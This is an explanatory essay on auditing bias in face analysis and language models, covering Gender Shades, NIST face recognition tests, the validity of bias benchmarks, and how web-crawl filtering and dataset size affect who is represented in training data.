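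*Gender Shades* probably prompted the fixes at the companies it named, but it is much harder to show that it improved the rest of the industry. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their updates, and the largest gains came where it had found the largest errors. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The companies could also have tuned their software to this kind of portrait, since the paper explained how to rebuild the benchmark and IBM had made its own version.

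Amazon rejected the result. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud division, objected that guessing gender is a different task from identifying people and that the auditors had used an outdated version. He also said Amazon told police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence. Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product should doubt its others. More than two dozen researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, defended the audit in an open letter and asked Amazon to stop selling the technology to police.

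Amazon was right that the tasks differ, but its point about confidence is less persuasive, because a high threshold improves the score by leaving out the difficult faces. IBM had reported a 3.5% error rate on darker-skinned women for its updated service by counting only answers above 99% confidence, while the auditors measured 17.0%. A customer who needs an answer for every face would get an error rate closer to 17.0%.

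Amazon did fix at least the part of the problem that people were measuring. When Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested commercial software on celebrity photographs for *Saving Face* (2020), Amazon's identified gender correctly 99.75% of the time and Microsoft's 99.94%. Both were much less accurate on age, at 58% for Amazon and 74% for Microsoft, with gaps of roughly 10 to 18 points between groups. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, describes a test in which five commercial image-tagging services also did worse on people with dark skin.

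Classifiers that researchers train on public photographs still show the pattern Gender Shades found, misclassifying Black women more often than white women. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network on two public collections. It correctly classified 55% of Black women and 83% of white women with the first collection, and 65% and 79% with the second. With the first, it was also right about 93% of Black men but only 80% of white men, so it seems to have been biased towards labelling Black faces male. Training on a more evenly mixed collection narrowed the gap between Black and white women to about six points. These classifiers are weak, misclassifying about a fifth of white women, and the results are little guide to the best commercial products, but a developer who starts from free data could easily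 build something similar.

### Recognising a person

Face recognition is a separate task from guessing gender. In one-to-one verification, as at a passport gate, software decides whether two photographs show the same person. In one-to-many identification, it compares one photograph with a database. Software that always guessed gender correctly could still often match two strangers or miss a true match.

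In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face recognition directly, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from government databases. It found demographic differences in most algorithms. Rates of false matches differed between groups by factors of ten to more than a hundred, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than three. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics* noted that NIST referred to Buolamwini's research but advised caution in drawing conclusions from such studies. NIST's own results supported her general concern, with much more data and on the task that matters to the police.

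The industry replied that error rates can be low even when the ratio between groups is large. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm that falsely matched Black women ten times as often as white men, but still only 0.1% of the time. That is reassuring at a passport gate, which makes one comparison per traveller, but in a search of 100,000 strangers the same rates would produce about 100 false matches for a Black woman and 10 for a white man. Search systems use stricter settings to avoid this, but those settings don't by themselves make error rates equal across groups.

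Some gaps are far larger. Verihubs, a company that sells identity checks, cites an example from a 2022 NIST report in which the same setting produced one false match in 25,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over. The March 2025 table of false matches in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are harder to tell apart than strangers chosen at random. NIST attributes false matches mainly to similar facial anatomy and finds them even in flawless photographs, so better cameras alone will not remove them.

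By May 2026 the large commercial services had nearly closed the original gap in gender classification, at least on the photographs that auditors used. That month Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that gaps between demographic groups were also shrinking in the latest programs for estimating age. The evidence on false matches doesn't support a similar claim for face recognition.

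### Bans, withdrawals and arrests

Campaigners and politicians used *Gender Shades* mainly against face recognition, which it had not tested. Amazon shareholders cited it in asking the company to stop selling the technology to police, and Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to federal agencies. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, restricted or banned government use of face recognition. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial justice, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The audit had given critics a memorable number, but the companies acted more than two years after it appeared and within days of one another, which suggests that the protests were the immediate cause.

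The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this count without knowing how many searches the police ran.

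In Woodruff's case, the officers could have corrected the software's mistake by watching the footage. Police searches depend heavily on such checks. NIST distinguishes automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where a match must reach a minimum score, from police investigations, where an officer can review a ranked list of candidates. A list without a minimum score will include someone even if the culprit is not in the database, so police still need other evidence even with a more accurate algorithm.

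The link between unequal error rates and harm is clearer in the case of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff confronted customers because of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting that false matches were more common in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

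Old software can also stay in use long after better versions exist. In December 2025 Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* described a test in which the National Physical Laboratory found that the British government's system had higher error rates for women, older people and people with darker skin. The vendor, Cognitec, had already replaced the part of its software that finds faces in a picture, but the Home Office was still running an earlier version.

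## When do tests of bias measure what they claim to measure?

An audit can have a large sample and a narrow margin of error and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the intended concept. That concept, or construct, is usually something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, poverty or bias, so researchers measure an observable proxy instead.

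In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrowed this idea from the social sciences to explain how software comes to treat people unfairly. They point out that even measuring height involves choices, such as whether to count shoes. A kitchen designer who records only standing height may put the worktop out of reach of a customer in a wheelchair. Errors can also differ between groups. Men on dating sites exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more, so averaging thousands of profiles would not give a fair comparison between the two groups.

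Social standing is harder to measure than height. The simplest proxy for it is a person's income, and the table applies Jacobs and Wallach's seven aspects of validity to that proxy.

| Aspect | Question | Income as a measure of social standing |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly. A chief executive scores above a barista. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | No. It leaves out wealth, education and occupation, so a rich artist with a low income scores too low. |
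| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same concept? | Partly. Broader measures also count wealth, education and family size. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other concept by mistake? | Some link with race and gender is to be expected, but a perfect match with gender would be a warning. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Somewhat. It gives clues to what the richest and poorest people buy. |
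| Hypothesis validity | Do known findings hold when researchers use it? | Mostly. Poorer people have worse health, but students from wealthy families are an exception. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | It depends on the use. Britain's benefits system sometimes counted two monthly pay packets as one month's income and cut the claimant's payments. |

A separate question is whether a test is reliable, meaning that it gives similar answers when repeated. One rating system gave a New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a change that his teaching can hardly explain.

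Software that relies on a bad proxy can still pass the usual tests. Some American health programmes offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses, and choose them with software that uses the predicted cost of their care as a measure of need. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such system were Black. An engineer who compared its predictions with the eventual bills might have found nothing wrong. Researchers found the fault by comparing the actual health of Black and white patients with the same predicted costs.

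### What Gebru wrote and what others added

Gebru made a similar point about intelligence in *Race and Gender*. Some researchers report that men are overrepresented among both the highest and the lowest IQ scores, and conclude that men vary more in intelligence. She objected that the finding applies only to the test, and that white men designed the test around their own idea of being clever. The first objection is sound. The second is a good reason to check the test's content, but who designed the test doesn't determine what it measures.

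People other than Gebru did most of the systematic work on validity. Jacobs and Wallach supplied the framework. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) used the idea of validity to dispute that a few popular benchmarks can represent progress towards general AI. Raji and Bender have both written with Gebru, but she was not an author of that paper. She mainly contributed the audits and comments on their limits.

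### Gender, skin and toxicity

Software that guesses gender from a face chooses from a fixed list of answers, and the products in the *Gender Shades* audit had two. Gebru later objected that such software treats gender as static, although people present it differently across cultures, and that its makers often train it on data with few or no transgender and non-binary people. She also cites a survey in which 56% of people who were regularly misgendered at work had attempted suicide. That figure shows how vulnerable this group is, but it doesn't measure how much harm the software adds.

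Gender is often itself a proxy for something else. The clothing chain Urban Outfitters tailored its website to the presumed gender of frequent customers, but dropped the scheme after complaints. Some of those customers often bought clothes sold for the other gender. The company wanted to predict what people would buy, and it presumably had records of frequent customers' past purchases that it could have used instead of gender.

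Buolamwini and Gebru used the same two gender categories as the products they audited. They called this view of gender reductionist, and explained that their labels recorded only whether observers perceived a politician as a woman or a man. The companies' documentation did not make clear whether the products were supposed to detect gender identity or biological sex. The audit's error rates therefore measure how often the software disagreed with the human observers. This is a fair test of products sold to classify faces by gender, but even a perfect score would not show that the software can recognise how someone identifies.

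The audit classified skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which was made to sort people by how their skin reacts to the sun. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that the scale is skewed towards lighter skin and called it a starting point. Three of its six types can apply to people seen as white, which leaves few for the rest of the world. The audit also merged the six types into two groups, which hid any difference between medium-brown and very dark skin.

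The scale is only an indirect measure of race. Gebru defended using it by quoting the sociologist Ellis Monk, who pointed to studies suggesting that inequalities linked to skin tone among African Americans often rival or exceed those between Black and white people. On that view, skin tone matters in its own right. But the audit did not show that skin colour caused the errors, and IBM's later experiments with lightened photographs suggested that skin colour explained little of the gap.

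Auditors of language models often use one program to evaluate another. A well-known example is Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how offensive a comment is. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) explain in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* that Perspective gave unfairly high scores to comments containing words such as "woman" or "gay" because people had often used those words disrespectfully in its training data. A site that relied on the scores could remove comments in which gay people describe themselves.

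*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020) measured this effect with 1,000 sentences from Reddit. The researchers replaced a pronoun in each with a phrase about disability and recorded the change in the toxicity score, which runs from 0 to 1. The average rise was 0.057 for phrases that guidelines discourage and 0.007 for recommended ones. A rise of 0.007 would rarely change a moderator's decision, although some individual phrases may have had much larger effects.

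Perspective also makes the opposite mistake of rating hostile comments as too mild. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), disabled people rated the toxicity of a set of comments that demeaned them at 7.07 on average, while Perspective rated it at 2.60. Moving the threshold for removal cannot fix both faults, because a lower threshold catches more harmless comments as well as more hostile ones. The service will close at the end of 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and researchers will then be unable to use it to repeat earlier audits.

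### Why an audit cannot find every bias

In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and colleagues gave three reasons why audits of language models cannot discover every risk. One is that automatic scoring tools such as Perspective are unreliable. Auditors depend on these tools because nobody can read millions of generated sentences. If a tool gives a worse score to any sentence that names a minority, an audit may count friendly text as hostile.

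Auditors also have to choose in advance which groups to compare. The studies that Bender and colleagues reviewed generally began with traits that US law protects, such as race and gender. An audit that never compares castes cannot find caste bias, however many sentences it covers. *Lost in Translation* (2026) lists later bias tests rebuilt for Korean, Chinese and Indian settings. It also lists a collection of parallel stereotypes in 16 languages by Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, and her colleagues. Such tests cover more of the known prejudices, but they still miss those that nobody thought to include.

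People disagree about what counts as harm, and their views change. The #MeToo movement challenged behaviour that many people had considered acceptable, and men and women still judge online sexual harassment differently. Any single definition of harm in a program will contradict some people's views. Bender and colleagues concluded that building such a definition into a product is always political, even if the developer only wants to preserve existing norms. An auditor can still measure harm, for example by scoring the same texts once by women's ratings and once by men's, and publishing both results.

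People disagree about fairness itself in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Suppose such a program assesses 100 people in each of two groups, and police later rearrest 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups, the program flags 60% of those rearrested, and 60% of its flags are correct.

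| | Flagged | Correctly | Wrongly | Share of people not rearrested who were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Group B | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups, and Northpointe used this kind of equality to defend its program, COMPAS. But among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. The journalists who investigated COMPAS objected to a gap of this kind. When rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect program cannot meet both standards. More data will not settle which standard to use, because the two reflect different values.

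### When the audit itself does harm

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues warned that auditing can "harm the very populations these measures are meant to protect". They described five ethical concerns about audits of face analysis, including privacy, tuning systems to the test and the acceptance of harmful tasks.

To test whether software works for a small group, an auditor needs pictures of its members, labelled by the trait that exposes them to discrimination. A larger and more varied collection makes a better test but intrudes on more people. Buolamwini and Gebru limited the intrusion by using politicians, whose portraits governments had put online under permissive licences, and *Saving Face* used celebrities. Both choices make the test less realistic, since public figures are better groomed and better photographed than most people.

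Outsiders can check a public test, but companies can tune their systems to it. Keeping the test secret makes that harder, but then everyone has to trust whoever runs it. In *Saving Face*, Amazon's results were much better on gender than on age, which is consistent with tuning to the test, though age is also harder to guess.

A good result can also make a harmful product look respectable. If software guesses gender equally well for everyone, its maker can advertise it as fair, and transgender people's objections go unnoticed. *Gender Shades* is open to this criticism because its abstract presents "genuinely fair, transparent and accountable facial analysis algorithms" as a goal, which assumes that better engineering could make the technology acceptable.

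By the following year Gebru was arguing that some tools do harm no matter how accurate they are. She and Mitchell also drafted the open letter that asked Amazon to stop selling face analysis to police. Ending sales is a reasonable response if the audit served to disprove the companies' claims. But IBM and Microsoft used it to improve their products, and a company can't determine from an error rate whether to improve a product or stop selling it.

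### Tests of language models in 2025 and 2026

Doubts about validity extend beyond tests of bias. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Among papers that defined their concept, 47.8% used a contested definition. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. A benchmark may be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity, but users have no way to tell.

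Studies summarised in *Lost in Translation* found that many items in bias tests do not clearly express a stereotype, that different measures disagree about the same model, and that small rewordings that preserve the meaning can change the conclusion. Fill-in-the-blank tests also make it hard to distinguish a model that has learned that a stereotype exists from one that applies it, according to *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025).

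In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), including Jacobs and Wallach, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two tests of the same concept should rank models in a similar order. One of the benchmarks was BBQ, a popular bias test. In a question of the kind BBQ uses, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't provide enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly.

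BBQ accuracy ranked models more like a reasoning test than like the other bias tests. Its average correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with the other bias tests (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often publish BBQ accuracy as a new model's only bias score, and they may be able to improve it by making the model better at reasoning.

Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's gender and race scores resembled each other more than gender scores from different benchmarks did. Tests graded by a language model also resembled each other more than tests of the same concept did. But the team did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many tests at once. Bias may also be several different things, in which case weak agreement between tests would not be due to flaws in the tests.

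Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, applied ten tests of gender bias about occupations to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. BBQ and one other test found almost nothing, because the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. The other eight detected bias but disagreed on which models were most biased. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), no better than chance.

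The tests differed on the direction of gender bias. When models invented a person to fit an occupation, they followed male stereotypes, but when they had to choose between two equal candidates, they mostly favoured women. In a version of the hiring test about social class, models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model is biased against women or in favour of them, depending on the test. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose job candidates by name, which is arguably the right response, but it meant that the hiring test produced no score for that model.

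The researchers then added six weaker models to check whether the first ten had been too alike to rank. Several of the tests became more consistent, but their rankings still did not agree, which suggests that the tests measure different things. The study was small, with 12 to 40 questions per test, and could have missed weak agreement. Raising a test's reliability from *r* to *t* requires multiplying its number of questions by *t*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *t*)]. One test had 32 questions and a reliability of 0.113, so it would need roughly 1,000 questions to reach 0.8.

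### Is a flawed test better than none?

A measure can be useful without being fully valid. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high still shows whether someone has lost weight. Jacobs and Wallach themselves treat validity as a matter of degree and say that predictive validity concerns a measure's usefulness more than its meaning. On this view, a crude score that predicts real harm is worth having even while people argue about the definition of bias. *Gender Shades* supports this view because it used imperfect categories and still revealed large errors, which companies then reduced. The finding that eight of ten tests could still detect bias also supports it.

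For language models, though, little evidence shows that bias scores predict harm. Guey and colleagues cite earlier work finding that bias measures based on a model's internal representations of words correlated poorly with its behaviour in use. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes, which look for signs of bias inside a model. Probes scored 1.0 on specially constructed sentences but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A direct check would compare a model's scores before launch with outcomes afterwards, such as which applicants got interviews.

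Without such a check, a flawed measure can do more damage than no measure. The health software's cost predictions looked objective, and they directed help away from Black patients who needed it. This risk matters more as governments require audits. New York City requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act requires bias assessment of recruitment systems. Such an audit can expose a tool that rejects far more women than men, but it is a poor basis for choosing between vendors with similar scores, because a different test could easily reverse their order.

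## Does more data represent more people?

In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and colleagues argued that even a very large part of the web leaves people out, contrary to what the makers of early language models often assumed. They argued that people drop out at several points between holding a view and having it appear in training data, and that those who remain are more likely to hold a hegemonic viewpoint. If they are right, a bigger crawl repeats the same omissions.

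### Who drops out on the way

Some people never get online. Internet users are younger than people in general and more likely to live in rich countries, as OpenAI acknowledged in its notes on GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

People who are online do not contribute equally. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an earlier model, on pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls. Harassment also drives people away from sites that are formally open to all. Bender and colleagues cite cases in which Twitter suspended users who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts open.

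A crawler finds pages by following links, so it tends to miss communities that few other sites link to. *Stochastic Parrots* gives the example of a circle of older bloggers in the United States and Britain who write about age discrimination.

Filters then remove part of what the crawler found. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and the pages Reddit users had linked to. It was reportedly good at removing gibberish, but nobody measured what else it removed. Another collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), excludes every page containing any of about 400 "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Most of the words are about sex, and a handful are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list also includes "twink", slang for a young gay man, so one ordinary use of the word could exclude a page of a gay forum from the collection.

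Small losses add up over four such stages. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a population, and at each stage its members are only four-fifths as likely as everyone else to get through. The table starts with 1,000 people and keeps the number of people outside the group at 800 throughout, because only the ratio between the two groups affects their shares.

| Stage | Group | Others | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
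| Population | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Goes online | 160 | 800 | 16.7% |
| Stays on a platform | 128 | 800 | 13.8% |
| Crawler finds the text | 102 | 800 | 11.3% |
| Filter keeps the text | 82 | 800 | 9.3% |

If a group starts with share *p*, and its chance of passing each of *k* stages is *r* times everyone else's, its final share is *pr*^*k* / (*pr*^*k* + 1 − *p*). This doesn't depend on the size of the crawl. Collecting ten times as much text brings in ten times as much from the group and from everyone else alike, so the group's share stays at 9.3%.

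The rates in the example are invented, and real ones may not all shift a group's share in the same direction. Young people are overrepresented on Reddit, for instance, which could offset losses elsewhere. A larger crawl could also raise a group's share if it reached obscure blogs that a smaller one had missed. The argument therefore applies to collecting more data by the same process, and it doesn't show that a larger dataset can never help.

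Bender and colleagues also made the stronger claim that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the population. Their figures do not establish this, because they mostly describe who uses a few websites, not what those people write. Bender and colleagues also cite a count of GPT-2's training data, in which 63,000 documents came from banned sections of Reddit and 272,000 from unreliable news sites, less than 1% and about 3% of some 8 million documents. Such text was certainly present, but showing that it was overrepresented would require a comparable figure for the public.

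### How a huge sample can be worth 400 people

Statisticians have a more exact way to compare the size of a sample with its quality. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the difference between a sample's average and the population's average is always the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much they differ. If everyone agreed, one response would be enough. The middle term depends on *f*, the fraction of the population in the sample. It is zero for a complete census and grows as the sample shrinks. The first term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. It is close to zero when chance alone decides who takes part, but usually not when people select themselves.

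Meng applied this to the 2016 American presidential election. He estimated from a large survey that ρ was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. Suppose that 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, state a preference, and that half the population supports Trump. Then σ is 0.5 and the middle term is √99, or 9.95. The size of the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, about 2.5 percentage points.

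A random sample of 2.3 million would typically be off by about 0.03 points, and a random sample of only 400 would be as accurate as the 2.3 million volunteers. This results from a tiny difference in response rates, equivalent to 0.95% of Trump's supporters responding and 1.05% of everyone else. Someone who treated the volunteers as a random sample would report a very narrow margin of error around the wrong number, and more volunteers would make that margin even narrower.

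In the four-stage example, more data would not reduce the error. Raising *f* shrinks the middle term, but if the crawler keeps missing the group at the same relative rate, ρ grows and cancels the gain. A developer also cannot estimate ρ from the crawl, because it contains nothing about the people missing from it.

The formula covers averages, but a language model does more than report the average of its training text. It can continue a sermon in one style and a football report in another. To learn a style, it needs enough examples, whatever their share of the total, and a group with 9% of a huge crawl may supply far more text than a group with 20% of a small one. Meng's result applies most directly when someone asks a model what people generally think and it answers as if its training text were a fair sample.

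### What the word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured how the word list affected C4. The study is not entirely independent of *Stochastic Parrots*, because its team included Margaret Mitchell and William Agnew, whom Bender and colleagues credit with pointing out the effect on LGBTQ sites.

C4 comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. The team compared the standard version, which has 365 million documents, with a version made without the word list, which has 395 million. They sorted the documents by dialect using a program trained on 60 million tweets that had been matched by location to census data on race and ethnicity.

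| Most likely dialect | Removed by the list | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

Much of what the list removed was harmless. The team grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. In a small sample the team read by hand, 22% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the documents in that sample were offensive or sexual, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

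The word list accounts for only a small part of the shortage of African American English. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found that African American English made up just 0.11% of even the version without the list. If the counts are right, most of the loss happened before the list was applied.

C4's geography also suggests that the dataset underrepresented some countries' writers even before the word list removed pages. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of its pages. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03% as many. Many websites use servers abroad, so these figures exaggerate the imbalance between writers, but probably not by enough to explain the ratio of 3,000 to one between the United States and Nigeria. The largest single source in C4 was Google's patent site, which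 includes some machine-translated text and is a poor record of how people talk.

The dialect counts are unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to check documents that the same program had picked out of C4. The annotators recognised the dialect in 44.7% of the documents where the program's confidence was 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those where it was above 90%. Many of the misidentified documents were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% removal rate may therefore partly reflect the list's effect on song lyrics and junk pages. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

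### Bigger collections since C4

*Data Caricatures* comes closest to testing the effect of size directly for text, because it covers 12 openly available collections. The share of African American English does not rise with the number of documents. The program found 0.07% in C4, 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which has 20.8 billion documents, and 0.03% in FineWeb, which has 48.6 billion. Strict filtering seems to matter more than size. RedPajama-v2 is lightly filtered, while a version of FineWeb that keeps only educational text had 0.0009%.

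FineWeb's 0.03% still comes to more than 10 million documents, compared with about 280,000 in C4. Training on FineWeb would therefore expose a model to far more of the dialect, or at least of the text the program classifies as the dialect. A model can learn more about a minority from a bigger crawl even if the minority's share of the data doesn't grow.

Extra documents help represent a group only if they are good examples of how its members use language. Around 12% of the supposed African American English in C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people ask a doctor or a chatbot for help. Annotators thought 51% of the texts in which they recognised the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some of these were social media advertisements from companies imitating the dialect.

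Newer filters use trained classifiers instead of word lists, but they have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to keep mainstream white English. However, they chose the documents with the same unreliable program, so some filters may have been right to reject junk. In a second test, 11 of the 16 favored transcripts of real conversations in African American English over tweets and lyrics. Such transcripts are rare online, so a developer who wants everyday speech would probably do better to collect some than to adjust the filter.

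Bender and colleagues recommended a similar kind of deliberate selection and suggested sources such as oral histories. C4 offers a little evidence that the choice of source matters. In paragraphs that mentioned Jewish people, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mentioned Arabs. The gap was narrower in articles from the New York Times and absent in articles from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model built on C4 also favoured "Jewish" over "Arab" in tests, although Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused the model's bias.

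### Did hateful content grow with LAION?

LAION is a set of collections that pair web images with their captions, and developers have used it to train image generators. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared its 400-million-pair version with an English version of about 2.3 billion pairs. They drew 3.2 million captions from the smaller version and 12.8 million from the larger, and ran them through Pysentimiento, a program that scores text for hateful, targeted or aggressive speech. A caption failed if any score exceeded 0.5.

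The failure rate was 0.298% in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger, a difference of 46 captions per 100,000. Birhane and colleagues reported an increase of about 12%, which is cautious because they compared the top of the likely range for the smaller collection with the bottom of the range for the larger one. Comparing the two rates directly gives about 15%.

Chance can't explain the difference, but size may not be the cause. Both collections keep a picture and its caption only if another program scores the match between them highly enough, and LAION lowered the required score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues acknowledged that this could explain part of the rise. The hate detector is also crude, as automatic toxicity detectors often are. It gave a caption begging readers to tell a man to burn his trousers an aggression score of 0.517, which was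 high enough for the caption to be flagged.

The researchers also tested models trained on the two collections. They showed each model 597 standardised portraits from the Chicago Face Database, and it chose the best of eight labels for each one. The labels included "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "thief" and "criminal". *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models. The table shows how often three model designs chose "criminal", with the result for the smaller collection before the arrow and the result for the larger one after it.

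| Group | ViT-B-32 (151 million parameters) | ViT-B-16 (150 million) | ViT-L-14 (428 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% → 80% | 89% → 49% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 98% → 51% | 84% → 38% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 89% → 33% | 63% → 27% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 89% → 10% | 42% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 81% → 8% | 44% → 33% | 21% → 41% |

With more data, the largest model applied criminal labels much more often and the two smaller ones less often, so the 2023 headline that such labels for Black men had quintupled holds only for the largest model. White men's rate also rose steeply in that model, so the gap between Black and white men is a better measure of racial bias. The gap widened from 4 to 16 percentage points in the largest model and from 10 to 46 in ViT-B-32, even though ViT-B-32's overall rate fell. It narrowed slightly in ViT-B-16.

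These experiments show that more data can leave a model's racial bias in place or increase it, but they can't establish a general rule. Seven of the eight labels were insulting, and the researchers warned that different labels or wording could easily reverse the results. The training runs may also have differed in more than their data.

Other comparisons also give little evidence that larger datasets correct bias. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes earlier research in which one measure of gender skew was twice as high in the larger LAION collection as in the smaller one. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that models trained on larger datasets more closely reproduced the pattern of snap judgements people make about character from faces. A plausible interpretation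 is that more data makes a model reflect its sources more closely, including their prejudices.

### Can post-training repair the damage?

All of this evidence concerns web data or models trained directly on it, but current chatbots also go through post-training, in which developers reward some answers and discourage others, before people use them. A model can encode the fact that people associate nursing with women and still be trained to give answers that don't presume a nurse is a woman. Someone can therefore accept everything in the sections above about filters and crawls but deny that the bias reaches the user.

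This reply works best for open stereotyping. Guey and colleagues found almost no gender bias in recent models on some tests, and the models' hiring choices mostly favoured women. Web text full of male stereotypes seems unlikely to produce that preference by itself, so post-training is probably the cause. If so, post-training can overcorrect bias as well as reduce it.

Prejudice against a dialect has been harder to remove. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models texts in African American English and in standard English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. Training on human preferences had improved what the models said openly about Black people but not these hidden judgements. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result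 does not establish how strong the prejudice is in 2026. But it shows why a developer who tests only for open insults could wrongly believe the problem was solved.

Post-training also changes whose opinions a model expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models poorly matched the views of some groups, including people over 65. Those models are now obsolete, but the people who write the guidelines and rate the answers still have a great deal of influence over the opinions a model expresses. Like Reddit's users, they are not a random sample of humanity.

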